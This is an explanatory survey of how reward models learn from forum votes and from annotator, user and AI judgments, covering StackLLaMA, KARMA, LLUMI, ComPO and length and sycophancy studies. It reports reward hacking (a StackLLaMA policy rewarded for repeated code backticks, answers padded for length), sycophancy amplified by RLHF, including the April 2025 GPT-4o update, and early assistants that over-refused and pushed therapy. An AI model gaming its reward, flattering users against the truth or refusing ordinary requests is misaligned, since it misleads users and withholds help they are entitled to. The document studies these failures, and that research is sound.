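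Developers can also train reward models with few labels and no votes. In *GRAM-R²* (2025), a reward model predicts which answer is better in unlabeled pairs, a second model writes a justification for each prediction, and the reward model then trains on the results. This method can use far more text than forum users have voted on, but the labels start out as the reward model's own predictions, which can be wrong.

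Work from October 2026 also uses comparisons that need no annotator. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a large reward model on an ordering already implicit in a dataset and used it as the reference judge for its experiments. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a reward model for images and text to score a caption from the web above a deliberately altered copy. Anthropic's Wikipedia pairs worked in much the same way, except that vandals had made the alterations.

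The caption study also gives a reason to be careful with benchmark scores like WorldPM's. Two reward models trained on different halves of the altered captions tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging whether a caption described things not in the picture. The researchers then retrained the reward model on captions written by the policy and labeled by an automatic checker. The new version reduced the policy's invented details but scored lower on every reward benchmark.

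## What happens when forum votes are the main training signal

Preference model pretraining trains a reward model on forum votes before training it on labels that people make for a particular task. Some developers have skipped the second step or used only a few hundred labels. A reward model trained this way can predict votes fairly well but still misjudge answers written by chatbots, which it has to score during policy training.

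### Why a vote-trained model misjudges chatbots

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues measured this problem in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023). They trained a reward model with about 220 million parameters on votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. They then used it to compare pairs of answers to 500 difficult research questions, such as how the Aztecs' location and environment helped them conquer an empire. GPT-4, ChatGPT and an open model called Vicuna wrote the answers, in some cases after searching the web. At least three people also judged each pair.

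The reward model agreed with the majority of the judges 38.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had learned a systematic preference that conflicted with the judges'. People preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's 94% of the time, but the reward model agreed with them on only 28% of those pairs. When it ranked answers from seven sources, it tended to put those from text-davinci-003, an older and weaker OpenAI model, first.

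Rosset and colleagues give three causes. First, the reward model was trained on Stack Exchange answers written by people, so it had not seen the style chatbots write in. Second, votes are noisy, as described above. Third, forum members rarely post answers that ignore the question, so the model had no examples of off-topic text. It even scored answers to a different question above chatbot answers that drew on relevant evidence.

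Style is a more likely explanation for the 38.3% than noise in the votes. Random noise would pull agreement towards 50% but not below it. Annotators also preferred the most popular human answer to a question over the least popular one in 79% of 134 pairs, so the votes were usually right in clear cases. The team's attempts to repair the model also suggest that style was the cause.

### Adding five kinds of pairs

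The team built new pairs of answers in which one should be better for a known reason, and added them to the vote data one kind at a time. They trained each version of the model for the same number of steps, so the later versions did not benefit from longer training.

| Pairs added | Better answer | Worse answer | Agreement with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (votes only) | More votes | Fewer votes | 38.3% |
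| Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a related question | 34.2% |
| Grounding | ChatGPT with search results | ChatGPT without them | 56.5% |
| Truthfulness | A ChatGPT answer | The same answer with false claims put in | – |
| Relevant evidence | ChatGPT with relevant passages | ChatGPT with irrelevant passages | 65.9% |
| Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two most popular answers | A less popular answer | 66.8% |

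To make the relevance pairs, the team found ten related questions for each question and sampled from their answers, favouring popular ones. These off-topic answers were likely to be as long and well written as the real ones, so the model had to compare the answer with the question to tell them apart. This worked well for its purpose. In one test, the model had to find a question's top-voted answer among its other answers and about 40 off-topic ones. The score is 100 if the top-voted answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The relevance pairs raised it from 31.2 to 64.3.

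The off-topic examples did not improve results on the comparison of chatbots, where agreement fell by 4 points. The chatbots' responses all addressed the question, so a lack of off-topic examples can't have been the main problem there.

The biggest improvement came with the grounding pairs, which were the first to include text by ChatGPT. Annotators preferred ChatGPT's answer with search results to its answer without them only 57% of the time, apparently because ChatGPT already knew enough to answer without searching. The team removed any type of pair whose intended winner won less than 70% of the time, so the remaining grounding pairs are those in which ChatGPT's answer beats an unpopular human answer or an off-topic one. The reward model may therefore have learned mainly that text in ChatGPT's style can be good, rather than that answers should be grounded in search results.

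For the truthfulness pairs, ChatGPT broke an answer into separate claims, made each one false but believable, and combined them into a fluent answer. Rosset and colleagues don't report agreement for this step, but the model's rankings seem to have got worse. On their scale, where 1 means a source always ranked first and 0.14 means it always ranked last, GPT-4 fell from 0.47 to 0.32 and text-davinci-003 rose from 0.24 to 0.41. This may have happened because ChatGPT wrote every losing answer in these pairs, which again taught the model to rank that style lower.

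The annotators also had trouble judging answers separately from their style. They preferred the most popular human answer to ChatGPT's deliberately false one only 61% of the time, so the team dropped that comparison from the training data as well. GPT-4 chose the human answer 87% of the time. Paid judges can therefore rate a fluent chatbot answer too highly, which is the opposite of the vote-trained model's mistake.

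Trained on all five kinds of pairs, the small reward model agreed with the judges slightly more often than the 2023 version of GPT-4 did (66.8% against 65.4%, with GPT-4 declaring ties in another 8.9% of cases). The fix also took fairly little data, since each kind of pair that used ChatGPT started from 35,000 to 69,000 questions.

Results were less dramatic on another test, which used 17,622 pairs of answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could search the web, with preferences from human annotators. The votes-only model was right on 51.1% of these, slightly better than chance. Training on the full set of pairs raised this to 58.1%, while always choosing the longer answer would have given 56.7%. So a vote-trained reward model is not always worse than chance on model-written text. Its accuracy depends on which models wrote the answers, and the added pairs help more on some tests than on others.

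OpenAssistant's developers had suspected this kind of mismatch after their disappointing results with reinforcement learning. Rosset and colleagues provide evidence that it can be serious, although they did not train a policy themselves. The mismatch could grow during reinforcement learning as the policy drifts further from anything a person would write.

### StackLLaMA: a policy trained on Stack Exchange votes

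In 2023 Beeching, Belkada, Lambert and colleagues at Hugging Face trained StackLLaMA, a policy, with votes as the only source of preferences. They wanted to show how to do every stage of RLHF with open tools. Collecting human feedback would have been slow and expensive, so they used Stack Exchange, which supplied questions, answers and votes in one place.

They started with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a guide to its training library, gives the steps:

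1. They trained LLaMA for a few thousand steps to predict the text of Stack Exchange questions and answers. This is the SFT stage, and it made the model more likely to write in the style of the forum.
2. They trained a reward model on 100,000 vote-derived pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and kept another 50,000 pairs for testing.
3. They used the reward model to train the fine-tuned model with PPO.

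To save memory, they froze the original model's parameters and trained only a small set of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

The policy sometimes earned high rewards for worthless answers. *StackLlama*, the team's account of the project, describes sudden jumps in reward during training. The answers behind these jumps were mostly repetitions of the three backticks that mark a block of code. Stack Exchange answers with code usually get more votes than those without, and the reward model had learned to reward the backticks. They are a reasonable cue on the forum, because people who open a code block put code in it. But no forum member had posted a page of backticks, so the votes couldn't teach the reward model that such an answer is worthless.

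The team saw this fairly rarely and expected the KL penalty to generally prevent it. An answer made of backticks is very unlikely under the reference model, so the penalty greatly lowers its score. The penalty works less well against subtler exploits. If the reward model overvalues code blocks, a policy can add an unnecessary code sample to a normal answer, and the resulting answer is still quite likely under the reference model.

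Rosset and colleagues later tested StackLLaMA's reward model on new material. It picked the preferred WebGPT answer 56.1% of the time, slightly less often than always choosing the longer answer would have. When it had to find the top-voted Stack Exchange answer among off-topic ones, it scored 26.8, while Rosset and colleagues' own votes-only model scored 31.2. StackLLaMA's model was about thirty times larger, but its size did not make up for the kinds of examples missing from its training data.

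It is unknown how much the votes improved StackLLaMA's answers. The team released the policy as a demonstration and left comparisons with other models for later. Hugging Face's *Llama-se-rm-peft*, the reward model's information page, describes the target as answers that Stack Exchange users would have rated more highly, and advises people to check the answers against other sources. It also warns that the model may copy its training data word for word. To measure the effect of the votes, judges would have to compare the policy's answers from before and after PPO.

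### KARMA: Reddit scores as a reward

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, compared models before and after training on forum votes. They wanted to teach models to recognise when humour, sympathy or directness suits a conversation. Reddit scores seemed a promising training signal because voters respond to tone as well as content. The method is named after these scores, which Reddit calls karma.

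The data contain about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts from 14,000 communities. Scott and Roberts labeled each comment separately instead of in pairs. A comment counts as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of the score of the comment it replies to, so a reply to a comment with 100 points needs at least 40. This adjusts for the size of the community and the popularity of the thread, but not for when people posted their comments.

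The researchers trained a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters to predict a comment's label from the comment itself, the post, the earlier comment and some neighbouring replies. It was right 70.8% of the time on new comments. They then used its estimate of the probability that a reply is rewarding as the reward in PPO, and trained six models from the Falcon, LLaMA and Pythia families. They trained two versions of each model, one with prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and the other with Reddit conversations. Both used the same reward model, so the UltraChat version shows the effect of the reward when the policy is given no Reddit text.

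Each table cell gives three scores, for the original model, the version trained with chat prompts and the version trained with Reddit prompts. Higher scores are better in this table.

| Model | Humour | Sentiment | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.498 / 0.514 / 0.527 | 0.584 / 0.620 / 0.608 | −23.3 / −34.6 / −31.1 | 0.393 / 0.391 / 0.369 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.512 / 0.528 / 0.535 | 0.629 / 0.634 / 0.626 | −21.6 / −35.1 / −38.4 | 0.653 / 0.643 / 0.623 |
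| LLaMA 8B | 0.509 / 0.512 / 0.516 | 0.532 / 0.526 / 0.526 | −23.0 / −36.2 / −31.0 | 0.541 / 0.537 / 0.532 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.489 / 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.298 / 0.306 / 0.292 | −17.5 / −19.4 / −5.4 | 0.198 / 0.192 / 0.195 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.500 / 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.376 / 0.429 / 0.373 | −23.2 / −37.4 / −5.4 | 0.233 / 0.229 / 0.229 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.499 / 0.510 / 0.515 | 0.368 / 0.384 / 0.368 | −26.8 / −34.9 / −21.0 | 0.248 / 0.241 / 0.243 |

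Every model improved on the humour test, by at most 0.029, and Scott and Roberts describe these gains as significant. The best score after training was 0.535. If half of the texts in the test are jokes, guessing would score 0.5, so the models could still barely recognise a joke. The test also covers only a small part of what reading the room involves. Sentiment classification improved more clearly with chat prompts, by up to 0.053, though LLaMA got slightly worse. With Reddit prompts, only one model improved.

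TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With chat prompts, all six models scored lower on it, most of them much lower. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, so the models had probably not just forgotten facts. Scott and Roberts conclude that the Reddit reward itself conflicts with accuracy, which is plausible because votes measure approval.

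They also write that factuality fell in every condition, but in their own results the TruthfulQA scores of all three Pythia models rose with Reddit prompts. Two of the models ended with nearly identical scores, −5.435 and −5.436, although one is about 14 times larger than the other. This may mean that both had begun to produce similar, degenerate output rather than more truthful answers.

In the next table, lower scores are better.

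| Model | Toxicity | Stereotyping | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.058 / 0.041 / 0.070 | −0.133 / −0.239 / −0.203 | 0.482 / 0.383 / 0.182 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 / 0.038 / 0.078 | −0.123 / −0.268 / −0.221 | 0.470 / 0.355 / 0.210 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.069 / 0.070 / 0.093 | 0.023 / −0.026 / −0.101 | 0.998 / 1.011 / 1.103 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 / 0.061 / 0.028 | −0.192 / −2.070 / −0.321 | 0.001 / −0.011 / 0.003 |
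| Pythia 1B | 0.071 / 0.053 / 0.037 | −0.200 / −0.431 / −0.321 | −0.002 / −0.012 / 0.003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 / 0.039 / 0.057 | −0.207 / −0.240 / −0.205 | −0.003 / −0.010 / 0.002 |

Toxicity fell in five of the six models trained with chat prompts. Among those trained with Reddit prompts, it rose in three and fell in three. So the Reddit reward did not by itself make the models more abusive, and the rise in toxicity seems to come from training on Reddit conversations.

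The stereotyping test compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and to a version that goes against the stereotype. Scores fell in every model with chat prompts, but racial bias was an exception to the general pattern, and Scott and Roberts suspect that it came from the reward model. Lower scores are probably not always better. If zero means that a model favours neither sentence, as the test's design suggests, a fall from −0.192 to −2.070 is a move away from neutrality.

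The changes in sycophancy with chat prompts were not statistically significant. The two Falcon models became less sycophantic, LLaMA became slightly more sycophantic, and the Pythia models stayed near zero. This is too little evidence to show whether Reddit votes encourage flattery, a risk better documented for other kinds of judges.

KARMA's before-and-after comparisons show the effect of PPO with this reward, but they can't separate the effect of the votes from that of the rest of the procedure. To isolate the votes' effect, Scott and Roberts would have needed to train another set of policies with a reward model that had learned from shuffled labels. If those policies' TruthfulQA scores also fell, the votes would not be the cause. The LLaMA results need extra caution because the reward model was also from the LLaMA family, which may have made it easier for the policies to exploit.

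#### A better predictor that trained a worse policy

Scott and Roberts also trained a reward model that was given the subreddit's name and the time of posting. This raised its AUROC for predicting the labels from 0.750 to 0.772. Yet when they used it to train Falcon 1B, the policy's humour score fell to 0.491, below its starting value, while toxicity rose to 0.100 and sycophancy to 0.593. The results for Pythia 1B, the only other model they tried, were mixed.

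They attribute this to shortcut learning. The subreddit and the hour of posting are strong predictors of how many votes a comment will get, but they give no information about whether it suits the conversation. A reward model that relies on them can predict votes while learning less from the text. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two small policies, but it agrees with the StackLLaMA result on backticks. A developer can't tell from a reward model's accuracy at predicting votes how it will behave once a policy is trained to maximize its score.

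### LLUMI: votes from a crisis-support forum

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) built a writing assistant for volunteers who reply to people in distress, where bad advice can do serious harm. They used comments and votes from r/SuicideWatch, a closely moderated peer-support subreddit. They wanted a small model that an organisation could run on its own computers, so that sensitive messages would not go to an outside company.

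They began with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model that could already follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on 42,503 popular comments, taking up to three per post. They then trained it with DPO on 4,390 pairs. For pairs of two comments, they took the chosen comment from the top 2% by score and the rejected one from the bottom 15%, with a gap of at least 15 points, to get a clear difference in votes. In the other pairs, the chosen text was a popular human comment and the rejected text was a reply written by the fine-tuned model.

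Next, Kim and colleagues asked people recruited online to rate 840 replies from the subreddit, the new model and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The researchers turned these ratings into 675 pairs for another round of DPO, then repeated the rating exercise with different posts. The table shows average scores before and after that extra round. GPT-5-nano had no extra training.

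| Quality | Community comments | GPT-5-nano | LLUMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.93 → about 2.1 | 4.27 → 4.34 | 4.36 → 4.41 |
| Connection | 2.69 → 1.94 | 3.87 → 3.97 | 3.98 → 4.06 |
| Practical help | 2.28 → 1.80 | 4.39 → 4.32 | 4.04 → 4.24 |
| Safety | 3.15 → 2.95 | 4.52 → 4.59 | 4.47 → 4.49 |

Raters clearly preferred the model's replies to those of the community whose votes it had learned from. In the first round, its replies also scored higher on the remaining quality, readability (4.50 against 3.68). These results cast doubt on the pairs in which a human comment automatically beat the model's own reply. The raters did not score replies from the earlier version of the model used in those pairs, but they preferred machine-written text so strongly that many of the labels were probably wrong by their standards.

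The ratings don't show that the votes helped, because Kim and colleagues did not have people rate the original Mistral model or the version trained only to imitate popular comments. GPT-5-nano, which as far as anyone knows was not trained on this forum's votes, did about as well as LLUMI, so an ordinary instruction-following model may be enough to beat the average forum comment on these scales.

The value of the 675 rated pairs is easier to judge because LLUMI can be compared with GPT-5-nano, which did not change. LLUMI's score for practical help rose by 0.20 while GPT-5-nano's fell by 0.07, so the extra training probably improved LLUMI's practical help. On empathy, connection and safety, GPT-5-nano gained at least as much as LLUMI without any extra training, which suggests that the raters or posts had changed. Kim and colleagues report that LLUMI's lead over community comments on empathy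 grew from 49% to 106%, but nearly all of that growth occurred because the comments were rated lower.

LLUMI also moved away from the way people write on the forum. Its replies averaged 0.98 on a formality scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for community comments. After training on the ratings, its replies grew from an average of 239 words to 331 and repeated more words. The raters may have liked the detail, but someone in a crisis may not want to read such a long, formal reply.

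GPT-4.1 judged answers to counselling questions and scored LLUMI above GPT-4 for overall quality, 4.74 against 4.57. But LLUMI also had the highest score for unsolicited medical advice, 0.10 compared with 0.01 for GPT-4. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that votes may reflect what feels good to bystanders more than what helps the person who posted. They did not measure how the replies affected people in distress, and they present LLUMI as an aid for human volunteers rather than as a counsellor.

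The project includes a separate model that revises a volunteer's draft. Raters preferred the revision to the original 82% of the time. This model learned from revisions written by GPT-5-nano, so its success is weak evidence about the effects of training on votes.

### Telling the model which community voted

Most vote datasets mix communities with different tastes, so the model learns an average of them. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead puts the subreddit's name before each question, and otherwise uses ordinary SFT followed by DPO. A question about immigration can then have one preferred answer after "r/askliberal" and a different one after "r/Conservative" without the labels contradicting each other.

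The dataset has about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on finance, science, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. Like SHP, it only includes pairs in which the later comment scored higher, and the higher score must be at least double the lower one. It also leaves out pairs in which one comment has more than five times as many sentences as the other, which limits how much a model can learn from length.

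Kumar and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. To compare two policies, they showed GPT-4 an answer from each and asked which would get more upvotes in the subreddit. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the policy named first. "Imitation" is the model after SFT on the preferred comments. Neither it nor the plain DPO model was given the subreddit's name.

| Subject | DPO against imitation | DPO with community name against plain DPO | Wrong community name against right one |
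|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56.1 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Science | 55.3 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| History | 62.9 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Politics | 58.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.1 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

The comparison between DPO and imitation comes closer to isolating the effect of votes than anything in the other three projects. The same model was trained first to imitate popular comments and then to favor them over less popular ones, and its answers improved in every subject. But GPT-4 was judging how popular the answers were likely to be, so the improvement shows only that training on votes produces text that looks more likely to win votes. Ivison and colleagues' comparison of 14 datasets tested whether such training makes a model more useful in general.

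Adding the community's name gave a further improvement of about the same size. Substituting the name of another community from the same subject area made the answers worse, most of all in politics, so the model had learned differences between communities and not just that a name appears in the prompt. Imitation alone did not reliably teach these differences, since the imitation models with and without the name were nearly tied in every subject except history.

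Human judges also preferred the model conditioned on the community, by 46.5% to 37.1%, and rated the remaining pairs as ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Results for the two history communities were mixed overall. The judges were predicting what each subreddit would like, but only 58% of them used the subreddit they judged at least occasionally, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Both models were also weak by current standards, since 14.2% of the better model's answers and 18.8% of the other's were marked as gibberish by at least one judge.

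Giving reward models the name of the community raised their accuracy at predicting votes by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, similar to the small gain from specialised models in the VASTU study. The community is often clear from the question alone. Kumar and colleagues found that the name helped the policy slightly less when a program could guess the subreddit from the question.

In KARMA, by contrast, including the subreddit in the reward model's input made the policy worse. The results probably differ because ComPO gives the subreddit name to the policy, which can then adapt its answer to that audience. In KARMA, only the reward model had learned to use the subreddit and the time, and an ordinary chat prompt has neither.

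That also limits what ComPO can do for a general chatbot. Most users don't name a subreddit, and a developer who guesses one may guess wrong, which the table suggests gives worse results than the correct name. A correct guess is also risky because, as Kumar and colleagues warn, a model tuned to a community's preferences can repeat its stereotypes and create an echo chamber. And since Reddit publishes only vote totals, ComPO still averages preferences within each community, so someone in r/Conservative who dislikes the majority's favourite answers still gets them.

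## What the judgments of annotators, users and AI models teach a model

Annotators, product users and AI judges mostly rate answers written by chatbots, so reward models trained on their choices avoid the style mismatch that misled reward models trained on votes. But these judges tend to favour answers that are long, confident or agreeable. The preference is usually slight, but training can amplify it into a habit that shows up in nearly every answer.

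### From a small preference to a strong habit

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 pairs from Stack Exchange in which the longer answer had won 59.6% of the time. Suppose every answer is either long or short, and a reward model learns only length from these pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the long answer scores 0.39 above the short one, which matches the 59.6% split. The best policy under the PPO objective then multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.39/β). With β at 0.1, that is a factor of 49, so a policy that wrote long answers half the time before training would write them 98% of the time afterwards.

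With β at 1, the policy would write long answers 59.6% of the time, as often as voters chose them. Developers set β much lower because they want the better answer nearly every time, but the objective does not distinguish margins that reflect quality from margins that reflect habit. Bai and colleagues set the penalty at 0.001 for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. Training stops well before it reaches the best possible policy, so the actual shifts are smaller than the formula implies.

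Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers to a prompt that have some feature, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Under the best policy, that share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers with the feature, m₀ is the average over answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. In the length example, m₁ is 49, m₀ is 1 and Z is 25, so the share rises by 0.48.

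The factor p(1−p) is close to zero when a model almost never shows the feature. A model that assigns the right answer a very high probability therefore has little agreement to amplify. Averaging exponentials also lets a few very high scores decide the outcome. Suppose answers that correct the user score 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 10% score 0.5. Agreeing answers score lower on average, but with β at 0.1 their m₁ is 15, and a policy that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 94% of the time.

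### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Training on paid judgments made Anthropic's assistant more helpful. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the RLHF models to the starting model, and they liked the versions trained on weekly batches of fresh comparisons best. The gain from fresh comparisons did not come only from having more data. In a controlled run, Bai and colleagues replaced two-thirds of the oldest comparisons with newer ones while keeping the total the same, and crowdworkers still preferred the resulting policy.

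Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to compose the assistant's side of some conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, though the team warns that this may not reflect performance on real tasks. Crowdworkers had also supplied the training labels, so any judging habits they shared would have improved the model's results in these tests.

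Benchmarks don't have that problem. After RLHF, the two largest models scored higher on nearly all the standard benchmarks, and large models improved on TruthfulQA, where the Reddit reward in KARMA had mostly lowered scores. Small models got worse on many tests.

The difficulty came from combining the two kinds of judgment. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness did far worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. This makes sense, since the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Reward models trained on both kinds of comparison learned to judge both qualities, and larger ones handled the combination better. When the team gave harmlessness ten times the weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5%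 for the largest.

Early policies became far too cautious. Many recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because refusals such as "I can't answer that" score very well on harmful requests and are easier to learn than good answers to ordinary questions. The harmlessness data also had no examples of responses better than refusal, such as explaining what is wrong with a harmful request and trying to talk the person out of it, which the team called "hostage negotiation". Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly corrected the excessive caution.

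Bai and colleagues also tested how far a policy could raise its reward before the gains stopped reflecting real improvement. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. Both models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the scores from the model used in training rose further and further above the other's. This test can reveal quirks a reward model learned from its own half of the data, but not habits shared by all the workers, because those appear in both halves.

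### Length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. Annotators judged the answer pairs in WebGPT, and votes decided those from Stack Exchange. For RLCD, a language model wrote one answer when told to be helpful and another when told to be unhelpful. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, as judged by simulated annotators built from OpenAI models.

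| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens, before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO rewarding only length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the higher reward came from writing longer answers. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close its length was to a target. More surprisingly, the resulting policies won about as often as those trained on human judgments.

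The simulated annotators may be biased toward long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text than training with the length reward on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out easy ways to add length, such as repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive.

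WebGPT's labels had the weakest preference for longer answers, but the policy trained on them depended most on length. The exaggerated preference for length therefore begins in the reward model, before policy training. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most pairs and were confident about a few easy ones, where the longer answer had usually won. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. The Qwen team saw the same pattern early in training on forum votes.

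Other surface features behave similarly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how a set of them, including verbosity, correlated with the choices of people and of trained reward models. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the reward models had learned to favour features that people slightly disliked.

### Confident tone

Checking whether an answer is true takes annotators more work than seeing that it is long. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by models, and another group to look for ten kinds of error in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and much more than factual errors did.

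In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and collected ratings of 1,500 outputs. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was worded confidently. The crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

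Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. This alone doesn't show that annotators reward a confident tone, since better answers may also sound more confident. The errors that annotators missed are better evidence, because the researchers had checked those answers independently. Training on human preferences may also make models sound more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

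*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people's choices in RLHF datasets were biased against uncertain language. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey, describes research in which reward models scored plain statements above the same statements with words added to weaken or strengthen them. So reward models may just penalise anything added to a plain answer, rather than reward emphatic language.

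The problem persists in newer reward models. All those tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) favoured a direct wrong answer over a wrong answer that expressed doubt. When the right answer expressed uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores can teach a policy to drop its caveats even when it is likely to be wrong.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user rather than be accurate, is the best-studied of these habits. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes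 the chance that annotators prefer a reply.

The regression predicted 71.3% of the workers' choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but truthfulness also helped a reply win. The labels therefore reward both, and the two conflict only when the user is wrong.

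To study that conflict, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions. They compared replies that corrected the user with persuasive replies that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test, because a reward model had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

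The effects on sycophancy were mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But some kinds of sycophancy declined when the researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling). Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels are not its only source.

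Shapira and colleagues explain why the direction can vary. They took factual questions in which a user suggests or defends a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, so whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the mix of prompts.

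They also suggest that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, as in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, because someone who holds a misconception may pick the reply that confirms it. They did not test this.

#### How much agreement is a mistake?

Agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour, so counting it as sycophancy exaggerates the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a dataset of judgments from people in five countries.

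| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. The HH-RLHF column supports this conclusion, since workers favoured agreement less when the claim was invalid. But on moral and interpersonal questions, Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured it more when the claim was invalid.

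Even a weak preference for agreeable replies is of some concern. The replies in a pair were often equally agreeable, but when they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, roughly the same advantage that longer answers had on Stack Exchange. The harm depends on whether the reward model learns to reward agreement only when the user is right, which requires it to detect when that is the case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, so they couldn't check this.

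### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trained sycophancy into GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. It began rolling out the updated model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning to the previous version on Monday.

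The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks, so their contribution is likely but unproven.

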